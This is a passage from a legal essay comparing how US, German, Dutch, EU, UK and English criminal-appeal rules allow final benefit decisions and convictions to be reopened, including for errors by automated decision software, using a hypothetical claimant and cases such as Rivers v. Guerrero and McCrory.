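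Wrong approvals are even harder to detect from complaints. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS it would automatically approve every request until its software was fully working. Probably no one would have challenged any approvals that broke Medicare's rules.

### Waiting for complaints or drawing a sample

A complaint can bring in facts that the agency does not have, such as Palmer's scan at the other hospital. An auditor who draws her file at random would miss the scan but could find the surgeon's opinion, even if Palmer never objected. Both methods miss an error that does not show in the file and that nobody reports. A random sample can also uncover cases that were wrongly granted, and it gives an error rate that includes people who did not complain.

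Sampling works best for faults that software repeats. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. He argues that the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions, because one evaluation of a system can often cover many decisions. Much would depend on what the auditors check, since VA's own quality reviews did not cover the defect that the inspector general found in all 160 sampled decisions. A small sample can also miss a rare fault.

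Even a good sample leaves most of the affected people unidentified. The inspector general's auditors found nine death-benefit decisions with payment errors in their sample and estimated that there were 418 in total. If that estimate is right, about 400 more survivors received the wrong amount, and VA would have to search the remaining files to find them.

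## Grounds for reopening in administrative and data protection law

If VA searched its files and found the 400 or so survivors it had paid wrongly, it would still need legal authority to change its final decisions. Legal systems differ widely in when they give that authority. After a few years, some rules would let Palmer rely only on the surgeon's opinion on page nine and others only on the missing scan, while German social law would require the agency to correct either mistake. The table compares how six rules apply to a refused claim.

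| Rule | Ground | Deadline | Standard | Who may start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disability insurance | Any reason, then good cause, then mainly clerical errors and errors on the face of the evidence | One year, four years, none | "Absolutely clear" for an error on the face of the evidence | Claimant or agency |
| US Supplemental Security Income | Any reason, then good cause | One year, two years | Evidence "clearly shows" an error on its face | Claimant or agency |
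| US veterans' benefits: clear and unmistakable error | Wrong facts or misapplied law in the original decision | None | Undebatable, and decisive for the result | Veteran or VA |
| Germany, general rule (section 51) | Changed facts or law, new evidence, or grounds for a civil retrial | Three months from learning of the ground | New evidence would have produced a better result | Person affected |
| Germany, social benefits (section 44) | Misapplied law or wrong facts | Generally none, but back pay covers about four years | The decision was wrong and cost the person benefits | Person affected or agency |
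| Netherlands (article 4:6) | New facts or changed circumstances | None | Without them, the agency may refuse to look again | Person affected |

### Mistakes in the original file

The Social Security Administration's *GN 04010.020 Reopenings* (2025) allows staff to correct an error on the face of the evidence only if it is "absolutely clear" that the decision was wrong on the evidence the agency then had. Its examples include using another person's medical records and overlooking a birth certificate in the file. Evidence counts if it was anywhere in the agency's records, even if staff never connected it with the claim. So if a scanning system had attached the surgeon's report to a stranger's claim, Palmer could still rely on it, even though the automated program would never have read it.

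The same instructions rule out reopening if the first evaluation was reasonable and an official would only draw a different inference from the evidence. Palmer's chances therefore depend on the other ten pages. The program was plainly wrong if all her doctors call the injury permanent. But if one of them expected her to recover, the agency could defend the refusal as a reasonable reading of the file, even though nobody had weighed the two opinions. The scan would not help her on this ground, even if a note in the file mentioned it, because the agency did not have the scan.

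Time limits differ even within the Social Security Administration. Its *§ 416.1488. Conditions for reopening* (1980) applies to Supplemental Security Income and allows reopening after two years only for fraud or similar fault. If someone claimed both benefits on the same medical reports, a misreading of those reports could be corrected in the third year for one claim but not the other.

Officials do not seem to use their discretion mainly to turn people away. The Social Security Administration's *I-3-9-1. Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions* (2017) describes a general practice of reopening cases that meet the conditions and time limits. The agency's *GN 01010.480 Reopening Erroneous Awards* (2011) says staff should check whether reopening applies each time they receive a request, and explain the result.

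Veterans have a stronger right, because VA must revise a final decision, however old, if it contains a *clear and unmistakable error*. The usual test comes from *Russell v. Principi*, a 1992 ruling of the federal court for veterans' appeals. It requires that either the decision-maker lacked the correct facts, as they were known at the time, or VA misapplied the law then in force. The mistake must also be undebatable and must have changed the result. A veteran cannot add evidence, and arguing that VA weighed the evidence badly or failed to help collect it is not enough.

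A veteran who meets this test receives benefits as if VA had decided correctly the first time, which can mean decades of back pay. For less obvious mistakes, the two main routes are a supplemental claim with new evidence and a higher-level review of the existing file.

### When the law itself was wrong

Software applies the reading of the law its developers built into it, so a court ruling against that reading may cast doubt on thousands of old decisions, but it does not necessarily reopen them. Under the Social Security rules in the eCFR, a changed legal interpretation is not by itself good cause for reopening a decision. The agency makes an exception if the Supreme Court later finds a law unconstitutional and that law affected the result. Its lawyers have approved the exception for two rulings on same-sex marriage, so staff can treat an old refusal to recognise such a marriage as an error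 on the face of the evidence.

The Supreme Court took a narrower view of veterans' claims in *George v. McDonough* (2022). VA had denied Kevin George's claim in the 1970s under a regulation that the courts later found inconsistent with the statute. The majority held that applying the regulation was not a clear and unmistakable error, because VA had followed the rules in force at the time. By the same reasoning, a decision would not contain such an error if a program correctly applied a regulation later found invalid, but it might if the program misapplied a valid one. A claimant would therefore need to know whether the fault was in the code or the regulation.

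### Germany's two rules

Section 51 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act is close to a new-facts rule. Bavaria's equivalent, *Art. 51 Wiederaufgreifen des Verfahrens*, requires the authority to decide again if the facts or the law have changed in the person's favour, if new evidence would have led to a better decision for them, or if there are grounds that would reopen a civil judgment. The person must not have been grossly at fault for failing to raise the ground earlier, and must apply within three months of learning of it. This is fairer to someone who discovers a mistake late than a deadline that runs from the original decision letter.

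Palmer could use this rule for the scan but not for page nine. Under *Art. 48 Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen Verwaltungsakts*, also from Bavaria, the authority may withdraw an unlawful decision after it has become final, but the wording does not require it to. Austria has a similar new-facts rule. JUSLINE's *§ 69 AVG Wiederaufnahme des Verfahrens* covers decisions obtained by forgery or another crime, and facts or evidence that a party could not raise earlier through no fault of her own.

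A refusal with several reasons is harder to reopen. In *Kein Anspruch auf Wiederaufgreifen des vertriebenenrechtlichen Aufnahmeverfahrens*, a case about admission under the law on expellees, the federal administrative court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) ruled that an applicant has no right to reopening if one of the reasons would have justified the refusal by itself and no ground for reopening applies to that reason. Software can easily list every condition a claimant seems to fail, so she might need new evidence on four points when only one was ever in serious dispute.

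For social benefits, section 44 of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X) replaces this approach with a duty to correct. An authority must withdraw a decision, even a final one, if it withheld benefits because it misapplied the law or relied on facts that turn out to be wrong. Purely procedural faults do not trigger this duty. According to a court ruling summarised by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, the purpose is lawful administration and substantive justice.

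Under the federal employment agency's instructions to its staff, *§ 44 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen nicht begünstigenden Verwaltungsakts* (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2018), the person affected usually applies for reopening, but the agency must also act if its staff notice an unlawful refusal while handling the file or if an audit exposes one. It does not have to check old decisions at regular intervals. Staff generally treat an objection that arrives after the deadline as a section 44 request, so a person who is late and has never heard of reopening can still get a correction.

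The main limit is on back pay, which goes back only four years, counted from the start of the year in which the person applies. A request that arrives on 30 December 2018 covers benefits from 1 January 2014, but one that arrives on 2 January 2019 covers them only from 1 January 2015. If Palmer's claim fell under this rule and she applied in 2036, she would lose nearly six years of benefits, everything owed before 2032. American veterans, by contrast, receive full back pay if they can prove an undebatable mistake, but few can.

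German law gives some groups less back pay. For basic income support, it cuts the back-pay period to one year and requires an application within four years after the end of the year of the decision. Flüchtlingsrat NRW, a refugee council, has a model letter that asylum seekers can use to request back payments from January of the previous year. The letter relies on a 2022 Constitutional Court ruling against a 10 per cent lower benefit rate for single adults in shared housing, so people can copy it without finding anything new about their own case.

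### A partial return of the new-facts rule

How much a claimant must put forward under section 44 is less settled than its text suggests. For repeated requests, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit describes a three-step test from the Federal Social Court. If the request gives no indication of an error, the agency may rely on the earlier decision being final. If the claimant presents facts or evidence as new, staff check whether they are new and relevant. The agency must decide the case afresh only if they are.

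Applied strictly, this would bring back much of the new-facts rule. But according to a judgment excerpted by DGUV (2014), another panel of the same court took the view that the authority must always check whether it applied the law correctly, even if the applicant says nothing new. On either view, a request to check everything an authority has ever decided is too vague.

Palmer could probably meet the requirement by pointing to page nine. Someone whose claim failed because of a hidden rule in the software would find it harder to point to anything, even though they would not need new evidence that the law was misapplied.

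It would help to know how many section 44 requests succeed and how many of those depend on new evidence, but the success rate cannot be calculated from Germany's basic-income statistics. According to their methods report, Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Statistik zu Widersprüchen und Klagen im SGB II* (2025), the statistics cover objections, lawsuits and urgent court applications, but not the requests themselves. A refused request appears only if the person disputes the refusal.

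The statistics record why objections succeed. One category covers late documents, late cooperation and new arguments, another covers misapplied law, and a third covers poor investigation or record-keeping by the office. If offices recorded section 44 requests in the same way, they could show roughly how many corrections a new-facts rule would prevent.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Under article 4:6 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, a person who applies again after a refusal must put forward new facts or changed circumstances. If she has none, the agency may reject the application by referring to its earlier decision, or it may choose to reconsider. Since 2016, the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, has asked whether an agency's refusal to reconsider was "evidently unreasonable", which allows a narrow exception for the worst cases. Dutch courts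 take much the same approach to requests to revisit other final decisions.

The childcare benefits scandal severely tested this approach. For years, the tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over minor faults, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution to the childcare bill. A self-learning risk model helped select claims for closer checks, though officials made the decisions. In 2020, the data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

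The Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could take account of what parents had actually paid. Parents with pending appeals could rely on the ruling. Those whose decisions were already final had difficulty reopening them, because Dutch courts do not ordinarily treat a change in case law as a new fact. Many also had no new evidence to offer, since their payments were often already in the file.

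Parliament had to create separate routes to a remedy. A hardship law in 2020 allowed compensation. A 2022 act on the recovery operation brought together the later measures, including a lump sum of €30,000 after an initial check, a full reassessment and help with debts. Parents still had to come forward themselves, and nearly 70,000 registered before the deadline at the end of 2023. The authorities recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

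Article 4:6 was only one of the causes. The authority could have used its discretion to review its decisions, and the courts had approved its reading of the law for years. A German-style duty would have helped in one respect, since Germany's employment agency also applies section 44 to repayment demands, without the four-year limit. But it might not have been enough. When settled case law departs from the agency's interpretation, German unemployment law allows final decisions to be corrected only for the period after the new rulings. A similar limit in the Netherlands would have left most of the old repayment demands in place, so parliament would probably have had to act anyway.

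Dutch reform has focused on making decisions less harsh. In February 2022 the Council of State began to review more closely whether a decision's effects are proportionate, and in 2024 the government consulted on a bill to strengthen the protective role of the General Administrative Law Act. Closer review helps people who appeal in time, but it does not by itself reopen a final decision.

### When an agency takes back a grant

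Reopening can also hurt the person who received the decision, so legal systems tend to make it harder to withdraw a wrong grant than to correct a wrong refusal. Most of the Dutch parents, for example, had been granted the benefit before the authority reclaimed it.

In American disability insurance, the Social Security Administration (SSA) has only four years to correct an error on the face of the evidence if the correction would hurt the recipient. In an example from the SSA (2024), staff discover two old mistakes in one person's benefits. The 1995 mistake favoured the person and has to stand, while a 2001 decision that deducted too much can still be corrected. If an award is merely doubtful, the SSA tells staff to keep paying until they have resolved the question.

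Requiring new evidence can also protect a recipient. In a case reproduced by FindLaw, the Appeals Council wanted to reopen an April 1992 award because of the claimant's work. It accepted that this evidence was not new, since it had already been available to the judge. It then argued that the award contained an error on its face, but a federal appeals court rejected the government's argument that the work activity showed such an error.

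The US Department of Veterans Affairs may end a veteran's recognised link between a disability and military service only if it proves that the original grant was clearly and unmistakably wrong. After ten years, it must generally prove fraud or that the person lacked the required service or discharge. Under German law, an authority may not withdraw an unlawful grant if the recipient trusted it and that trust deserves protection (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, *§ 45 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen begünstigenden Verwaltungsaktes*, 2018). The recipient's trust is usually protected if they have already spent the money, but not if they knowingly gave false information.

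These protections work only if people use them. In 2024, German job centres run jointly with the employment agency issued about 2.75 million repayment notices for basic income support, according to the government's answer in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklung der Rückforderungen im Zweiten Buch Sozialgesetzbuch und im Dritten Buch Sozialgesetzbuch* (2025). People filed about 59,000 objections to withdrawals and repayment demands that year, a count that also includes job centres run by municipalities alone, so perhaps 2 per cent of the notices led to an objection. Between January and September 2025, 29.7 per cent of such objections succeeded at least partly.

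People objected to 4.8 per cent of the 2024 repayment notices for unemployment benefit, and 44 per cent of those objections succeeded at least partly. These figures come from case-handling software and do not meet the standards for official statistics. Many notices involve no mistake in the original grant, because a recipient may have started to earn more. Still, the figures are similar to those for Medicare Advantage, where few people challenge decisions but a high share of challenges succeed.

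A successful challenge can also take a long time. A German pension insurer recalculated a man's pension in June 2016 because the original projection had relied on an incorrect report from his employer. The Federal Social Court upheld the cancellation of that recalculation in November 2025, more than nine years later (judgment reproduced by Omnilex, 2025).

### Rights to contest automated decisions

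Newer laws on data and AI give people the right to an explanation, to a human reviewer or to complain, but they mostly do not specify what happens to a decision that is already final.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a company relies on a contract or consent to make such a decision, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. If a national law authorises the decision, as is common for public benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

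Article 22 does not require new facts and sets no deadline for contesting a decision. But it does not expressly require an authority to set aside a final decision, so whether a late challenge can change the result probably still depends on national rules on reopening. The right of access may be more useful at that stage. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people can obtain an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This explanation could provide the indication of error required for a section 44 request.

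Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a similar right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final choice. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not give people a right to a new decision. The Act's general start date was set as 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the proposal would delay, but it relies on that chapter's definition of high risk. If someone asks for an explanation late, the organisation may also have few records left to base it on, because the Act requires organisations to keep a system's logs for only six months unless other law requires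 longer.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, but only for online platforms. Under article 20, users have at least six months to complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. They need no new evidence, and the platform must reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient reason. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, so software cannot decide complaints alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Small platforms are generally exempt.

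In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old article 22 with rules that allow automated decisions more widely but give people the right to human intervention and the right to contest a decision. It keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Like the GDPR, it creates no general power to reopen decisions after an appeal deadline has passed.

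American state laws vary and keep changing. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, included a right to appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible, but the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations generally require businesses to let people opt out of the use of automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or loans. In many cases, a business can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to change the decision. The regulations do not apply to public agencies, so they would not help someone denied state benefits by an automated system.

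## The new-evidence requirement in criminal cases

Habeas corpus is a procedure for challenging an imprisonment as unlawful. After their ordinary appeals, people convicted in American state courts can use it to ask a federal court whether their conviction violated the Constitution. Congress restricted it in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 (AEDPA), which gave finality much of the weight that Bator and Friendly had wanted it to have. Depending on the stage of the case, the prisoner may have to rely only on the existing record, or may be unable to proceed without something new, such as new evidence.

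### Danny Rivers's two petitions

A Texas court convicted Danny Rivers in 2012 of continuous sexual abuse of a child and other offences, including possession of child pornography. After losing in the state courts, he had a year to file in federal court. The year normally starts when the conviction becomes final, and it pauses while a state court considers a properly filed request for review. The U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* (2023) also allows later starting dates, such as the day the prisoner could have discovered the facts behind his claim through due diligence.

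A prisoner's deadline is more generous than Palmer's, which runs from the date on her letter. If no reasonable search would have turned up a witness statement before March 2026, a prisoner has until March 2027 to rely on it. But according to Norton Tooby's legal guide *Post-Conviction Relief for Immigrants*, the year starts when he knows or should know the facts, even if he does not understand their legal significance.

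Rivers filed his federal petition in August 2017, arguing among other things that his trial lawyer had represented him badly. The district court rejected it in September 2018, and he appealed. While the appeal was pending, he obtained his trial lawyer's file. It contained a state investigator's report that labelled two crucial videos "NOT CHILD PORN", according to Law360. He asked the appeals court to add the report to the record, and then to pause the appeal or send the case back so he could present it. The court refused both requests, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Second habeas petition filed while first petition pending on appeal* (2025) recounts. In February 2021 he filed a second petition in the district court.

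The rules for a second petition are much stricter. Under section 2244(b), a court must dismiss any claim that a state prisoner has made before. He can bring a new claim only if it relies on a new constitutional rule that the Supreme Court has applied to old cases, or on facts he could not have discovered earlier through due diligence. Those facts must also show, by clear and convincing evidence, that without a constitutional error no reasonable factfinder would have found him guilty. A district court may consider the petition only if an appeals court finds that it appears to meet these conditions, and the prisoner cannot ask the Supreme Court to review a refusal.

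Rivers argued that his second filing only amended the first, because the appeal was still open. In *Rivers v. Guerrero* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a filing made after the district court has entered its judgment counts as a second petition. If Rivers had received his lawyer's file before September 2018, he could have asked to amend the first petition under far easier rules.

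Rivers's claim may well have been weak. The CJLF's *Rivers v. Guerrero* (2025), a summary by a legal foundation that supported Texas, notes that his daughter and stepdaughter described years of abuse and that three of his lawyers testified that he had admitted it. The investigator's report seems to bear only on the pornography charge. But the rule that stopped Rivers depends on when a document arrives, so it would also stop a prisoner with a stronger document, unless he could meet the test for second petitions.

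### Evidence that the state court never saw

New evidence can be useless even in a first petition. If a state court has already rejected a claim on its merits, the federal court must decide whether that ruling was unreasonable. In *Cullen v. Pinholster* (2011), the Supreme Court limited this review to the record that the state court had. The standard is also very deferential. In January 2026, in *Klein v. Martin*, the justices reversed an order for a new trial and repeated that federal courts should correct only "extreme malfunctions". The deference applies "even if the state court does not discuss the evidence at all", as Law360 reported, so even an error that is visible in the file can survive this review.

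Section 2254(e)(2) bars a federal hearing on new evidence if the prisoner failed to develop the facts in state court, with exceptions about as narrow as those for a second petition. *Shinn v. Ramirez* (2022) applied this bar even when the failure was the fault of the lawyer handling the state review.

One of the two prisoners in that case, Barry Jones, was on Arizona's death row for the murder of a four-year-old girl. A federal judge had overturned the conviction after hearing medical evidence about when the child was injured, which Jones's earlier lawyers had never developed. The Supreme Court held that the judge should not have considered that evidence. As in New Orleans, prosecutors made a correction that the courts could not. Jones left prison in 2023 only because they agreed to replace the conviction with a plea to a lesser charge, for failing to get the child medical help.

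The limit can also work against the state. At Gary Whitton's murder trial in Florida, a jailhouse informant lied about his own criminal record, and an analyst testified that the blood on Whitton's boots matched neither Whitton nor the victim. A retest a decade later matched the blood to the victim. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that when an appeals court considered whether the lie had affected the verdict, it should have ignored the retest, because the jury never knew of it (Ankney, in *SCOTUS Holds Federal Habeas Court May Not Consider Post-Trial DNA Evidence*). Justice Clarence Thomas objected in a dissent published by FindLaw that the Court had thrown out a 64-page opinion over one and a half sentences. The ruling makes sense as a way to judge whether the trial was fair, but less as a way to determine who killed the victim.

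### How much innocence a prisoner must prove

Under federal law, evidence of innocence mainly helps a prisoner get past procedural barriers. The prisoner still needs a separate constitutional claim, such as that the defense lawyer was incompetent or that prosecutors hid evidence.

| Rule | What innocence can do | What the prisoner must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Herrera v. Collins* (1993) | Possibly stop an execution by itself | A "truly persuasive" case, with an "extraordinarily high" threshold |
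| *Schlup v. Delo* (1995) | Let a court hear a constitutional claim that he failed to raise properly in the state courts | New, reliable evidence that makes it more likely than not that no reasonable juror would convict |
| *McQuiggin v. Perkins* (2013) | Excuse a missed one-year deadline for a first petition | The same as in *Schlup* |
| Section 2244(b)(2)(B) | Allow a second petition | Facts he could not have found earlier, and clear and convincing evidence that no reasonable factfinder would have convicted him but for a constitutional error |

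In *Herrera*, the Court only assumed for the sake of argument that proof of innocence could be enough by itself. The difference between the other standards matters in close cases. Suppose a judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that no reasonable juror would convict. The prisoner would pass the *Schlup* test but probably fail the one for second petitions.

The Supreme Court applied the *Schlup* test in *House v. Bell* (2006). Tennessee prosecutors had used semen on a murdered woman's clothes to link Paul House to the crime, and DNA tests later showed that it came from her husband. The Court held that House had not met whatever standard *Herrera* might set, but that he passed the *Schlup* test and could therefore pursue his constitutional claims. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2009. The Court also said that a judge applying *Schlup* must weigh all the evidence, old and new. Under a rule like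 this, Palmer's scan would get her file reopened, and the surgeon's opinion on page nine would then count as well.

In *McQuiggin*, Floyd Perkins waited almost six years after collecting his last witness statement to bring his claim of innocence. The Court decided that such a delay does not by itself bar the claim, but that a judge may treat it as a reason to doubt the evidence.

### When the law changes after a first attempt

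People convicted in federal courts use a similar procedure, a motion under section 2255. A second motion requires strong new evidence of innocence or a new constitutional rule. Marcus Jones had been convicted of possessing a gun as a felon when the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that prosecutors in such cases must prove the defendant knew he belonged to a group banned from having one. He had no new evidence, and the ruling didn't qualify him for a second motion because it interpreted a statute rather than the Constitution. Many appeals courts had let prisoners in his position file an ordinary habeas petition instead, but *Jones v. Hendrix* (2023) ended that practice. A federal prisoner who has already used his first motion may now have no way to argue that what he did was never a crime.

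The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowe v. United States* (2026) slightly eased the rules for federal prisoners. Michael Bowe is serving 24 years, ten of them for using a gun in a "crime of violence". Two later rulings suggest that neither of his other offences was a crime of violence. He first made this argument in 2016, before either ruling. By 2019 the first ruling had been issued, but precedent in his region still counted attempted robbery as violent. The second ruling removed that obstacle in 2022, but the appeals court dismissed part of his request because he had made the same claim before.

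The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the ban on repeating old claims applies only to state prisoners. Bowe must still satisfy the other conditions, and the Court expects very few claims to do so. It has since agreed to decide, in *Guerrero v. Johnson* (2026), when a new constitutional rule counts as "previously unavailable" to a prisoner.

### Is an expert's retraction a new fact?

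The hardest cases for a new-facts rule are those where the evidence is unchanged but experts now read it differently. In 1985 an Alabama jury convicted Charles McCrory of murdering his wife. The prosecution relied on Richard Souviron, a well-known forensic dentist, who testified that marks on her body were consistent with McCrory's teeth. In 2009 a report by the National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for identifying one person by a bite mark, and a 2016 report to the president reached a similar conclusion.

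McCrory asked the state courts for a new trial in 2020, and Souviron fully recanted under oath. Two other forensic dentists testified that the injury was not a human bite mark. The judge denied the request, reasoning that the new testimony could count as mere impeachment, meaning evidence that only gives a jury grounds to doubt a witness, and that the jury would probably have convicted McCrory anyway. He counted the mould of McCrory's teeth, which jurors could have compared with the mark themselves, as part of the remaining evidence.

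The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2024), in *McCrory v. Alabama*, agreed with that decision because lower federal courts had not yet worked through the constitutional question. But she explained that rules on new evidence fit changed science badly, because science usually shifts over many years and no one can name the day on which a prisoner should have discovered the change. McCrory had already sought relief in 2002, seven years before the national report, relying on a magazine article in which Souviron doubted bite-mark identification. An early attempt like this can count against a prisoner who returns with stronger evidence.

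Courts also look for evidence that points to innocence, such as a new witness or a DNA result. An expert's retraction only removes a reason to believe in guilt. In McCrory's case, the mould of his teeth and the marks on the victim's arm had not changed, but no modern expert could testify that the two were connected.

An expert's retraction that follows published research warrants much less caution than an ordinary witness's recantation, because other experts can test it. An ordinary witness who changes his story decades later may have given in to pressure or pity, and no one can easily check which version is true. Souviron's affidavit is new in that it did not exist at the trial, and it concerns whether the central evidence meant anything. It seems reasonable to treat it as a new fact about old evidence, though whether the remaining evidence would still have convicted McCrory is a separate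 question.

Software raises the same problem. Suppose the company that built Palmer's program announces in 2029 that the program often recorded permanent injuries as temporary. That would be a strong reason to read page nine, but a strict official could say that she has no new fact because the announcement doesn't mention her back.

In California, a change in the legal definition of "false evidence" reversed the outcome of a murder case. In 2012 the state's Supreme Court rejected William Richards's challenge to his conviction, although the dentist who had testified about a bite mark had retracted his testimony. Two years later the legislature widened the definition to include expert opinions that the expert has repudiated or that later science has undermined. The same court overturned Richards's conviction in 2016.

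### Texas article 11.073 and Robert Roberson

Texas passed the first such law in 2013. Article 11.073 of its criminal procedure code covers scientific evidence that contradicts the science the state relied on at trial. The evidence must have been unavailable then and be admissible now. The prisoner must also show by a preponderance of the evidence, a far lower standard than "clear and convincing", that he would not have been convicted if the jury had heard it.

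The first version of the law left some doubt about whether one expert's retraction counted as a change in science. The judges of the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals disagreed on this in the case of Neal Robbins, in which a medical examiner had changed her mind about how a child died. In 2015 the legislature responded by telling courts to consider changes in "a testifying expert's scientific knowledge" as well as in the field. Three years later the Court of Criminal Appeals overturned Steven Chaney's 1987 murder conviction, finding that discredited bite-mark testimony had been the "linchpin" of the case.

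A jury convicted Robert Roberson in 2003 of murdering his two-year-old daughter, Nikki, after doctors diagnosed shaken baby syndrome, based on the theory that certain head injuries show a child was violently shaken. Many doctors now doubt that such injuries alone can prove abuse. The Court of Criminal Appeals stopped his execution in 2016 so that a trial court could examine his claim, but rejected the claim in 2023. In October 2024 the court granted a new trial to Andrew Roark, whose conviction rested on a similar diagnosis. A year later it halted Roberson's execution again and told the trial court to reconsider his case in light of Roark's. Roberson's new ground for relief was therefore partly a ruling in another person's case. Prosecutors have argued that Nikki also had injuries from blows, which would make the two cases less similar.

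The trial court has still not held the hearing. The state missed a filing deadline in June 2026 (KTBB's *New development for death row inmate*). On 4 December, Roberson's lawyers asked the court to set dates and told it about a third case, in which Texas prosecutors had dropped charges based on the same diagnosis (KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing*).

Judges in Georgia and Tennessee reached opposite results in 2026. The Georgia judge vacated Danyel Smith's 2003 murder conviction and later released him on bond, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Father granted bond after conviction vacated in former shaken baby case* (2026). The Tennessee judge refused Russell Maze a new trial (Gerst, 2026, *Judge denies new trial to Russell Maze*). The facts of the two cases differ, so both judges may have been right.

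A generous ground for reopening a case doesn't help much if the final decider remains unconvinced. Melissa Lucio's original trial judge concluded in 2024 that she was "actually innocent" of killing her daughter, who may have died from a fall. In September 2026, a sharply divided Court of Criminal Appeals rejected that finding and left her on death row (Vertuno, 2026, *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row*).

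### England's "real possibility" test

In England and Wales, a prisoner who has lost an appeal can ask the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), an independent public body, to investigate. The CCRC can send the case back to the Court of Appeal but cannot overturn the conviction itself. Under the Criminal Appeal Act 1995, it may send a case back only if there is a "real possibility" that the court would not uphold the conviction. Under a 1999 judgment, this means more than an outside chance but possibly less than a probability.

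The possibility must normally come from evidence or an argument that nobody raised at the trial or on appeal. This is broader than a new-facts rule, because an overlooked argument about an old document can be enough. If Palmer's case fell under this test, she could rely on page nine unless somebody had already made the point and lost. The CCRC can waive the requirement in exceptional circumstances. Scotland has a separate commission with a different test.

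Most of the criticism concerns the CCRC's need to predict what the judges will do. Their past reluctance can discourage it from sending them similar cases, which gives them fewer chances to change their approach. If an agency trained software on past results to select promising reopening requests, the software would have the same weakness.

Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) rejected his case twice, according to The Justice Gap, a legal affairs magazine. In February 2025 the Law Commission, the official law reform body, proposed that the CCRC should first form its own view of whether a conviction may be unsafe. The Law Commission had received "persuasive evidence" that the present test may lead the CCRC to investigate too narrowly and miss lines of inquiry. In its announcement, it did not propose dropping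 the separate requirement for new evidence or argument. The consultation closed in June 2025, and the Law Commission does not seem to have published a final report by early December 2026.

Graham Zellick, a former chair of the CCRC, disagrees with the proposal. In an article described by The Justice Gap, he called it "absurd" to say that the test had created a culture of undue deference. He argued that the larger problem was a Court of Appeal whose judges vary in quality and often know little criminal law. If he is right, the court would receive more cases under a new test but would be no more willing to correct them.

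### Weak claims and withheld evidence

Defenders of the new-evidence requirement see it as an easy way to screen claims, because a judge can quickly dismiss a petition if the prisoner has nothing that the jury did not have. The CJLF warned that a victory for Rivers would have opened the door to thousands of others, and noted that the law already makes an exception for clear evidence of innocence.

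Requiring new evidence can favor weak evidence over older evidence that is decisive. Leonel Herrera's new evidence consisted largely of statements, sworn years after his trial, that blamed his dead brother. Such statements are easy to produce and hard to check. McCrory challenged 35-year-old testimony that the witness had since withdrawn. The *Schlup* test addresses part of this problem by requiring new evidence to be reliable, but prisoners who can show only that the jury misread the evidence it had still fail the test.

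The other main defence of the requirement is that it discourages people from holding evidence back. If federal judges accepted evidence that state judges had never seen, a lawyer might save it for a friendlier federal court, and the state would lose the chance to correct the mistake first. Some lawyers may do this, but a prisoner has little to gain from waiting years in prison, and Barry Jones's earlier lawyers had simply not developed the medical evidence. Palmer would have even less reason to hide a scan while living without benefits. Courts could deal with tactical delay by asking why the evidence is late and trusting it less if the reason is poor, as *McQuiggin* allows.

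A prisoner may also need the state's help to obtain new evidence. Rodney Reed, whom a Texas jury convicted of murder in 1998, wants evidence from his case tested for DNA, which he believes could clear him. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear DNA Appeal From Texas Death Row Inmate* (2026). Without the tests, neither he nor the state can know whether the evidence would help him.

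## Evidence that a model's decision was wrong

No test can show that a refused borrower would have repaid, whereas a DNA test can show that the wrong person went to prison. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) points out that bail decisions have the same problem, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot prove that he would have turned up in court. Anyone who challenges a prediction therefore needs other evidence. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) works out which evidence should make a decision-maker reverse a model's decision, and concludes that the best-known methods for explaining a model's output don't provide it.

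### Three decisions about one loan

Anna Weiss, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan. The bank approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues would distinguish three decisions about her:

- The *normatively correct decision* follows the fact that the bank cares about. If *y* = 1 means that Weiss would repay and *y* = 0 that she would not, the bank should lend when *y* = 1.
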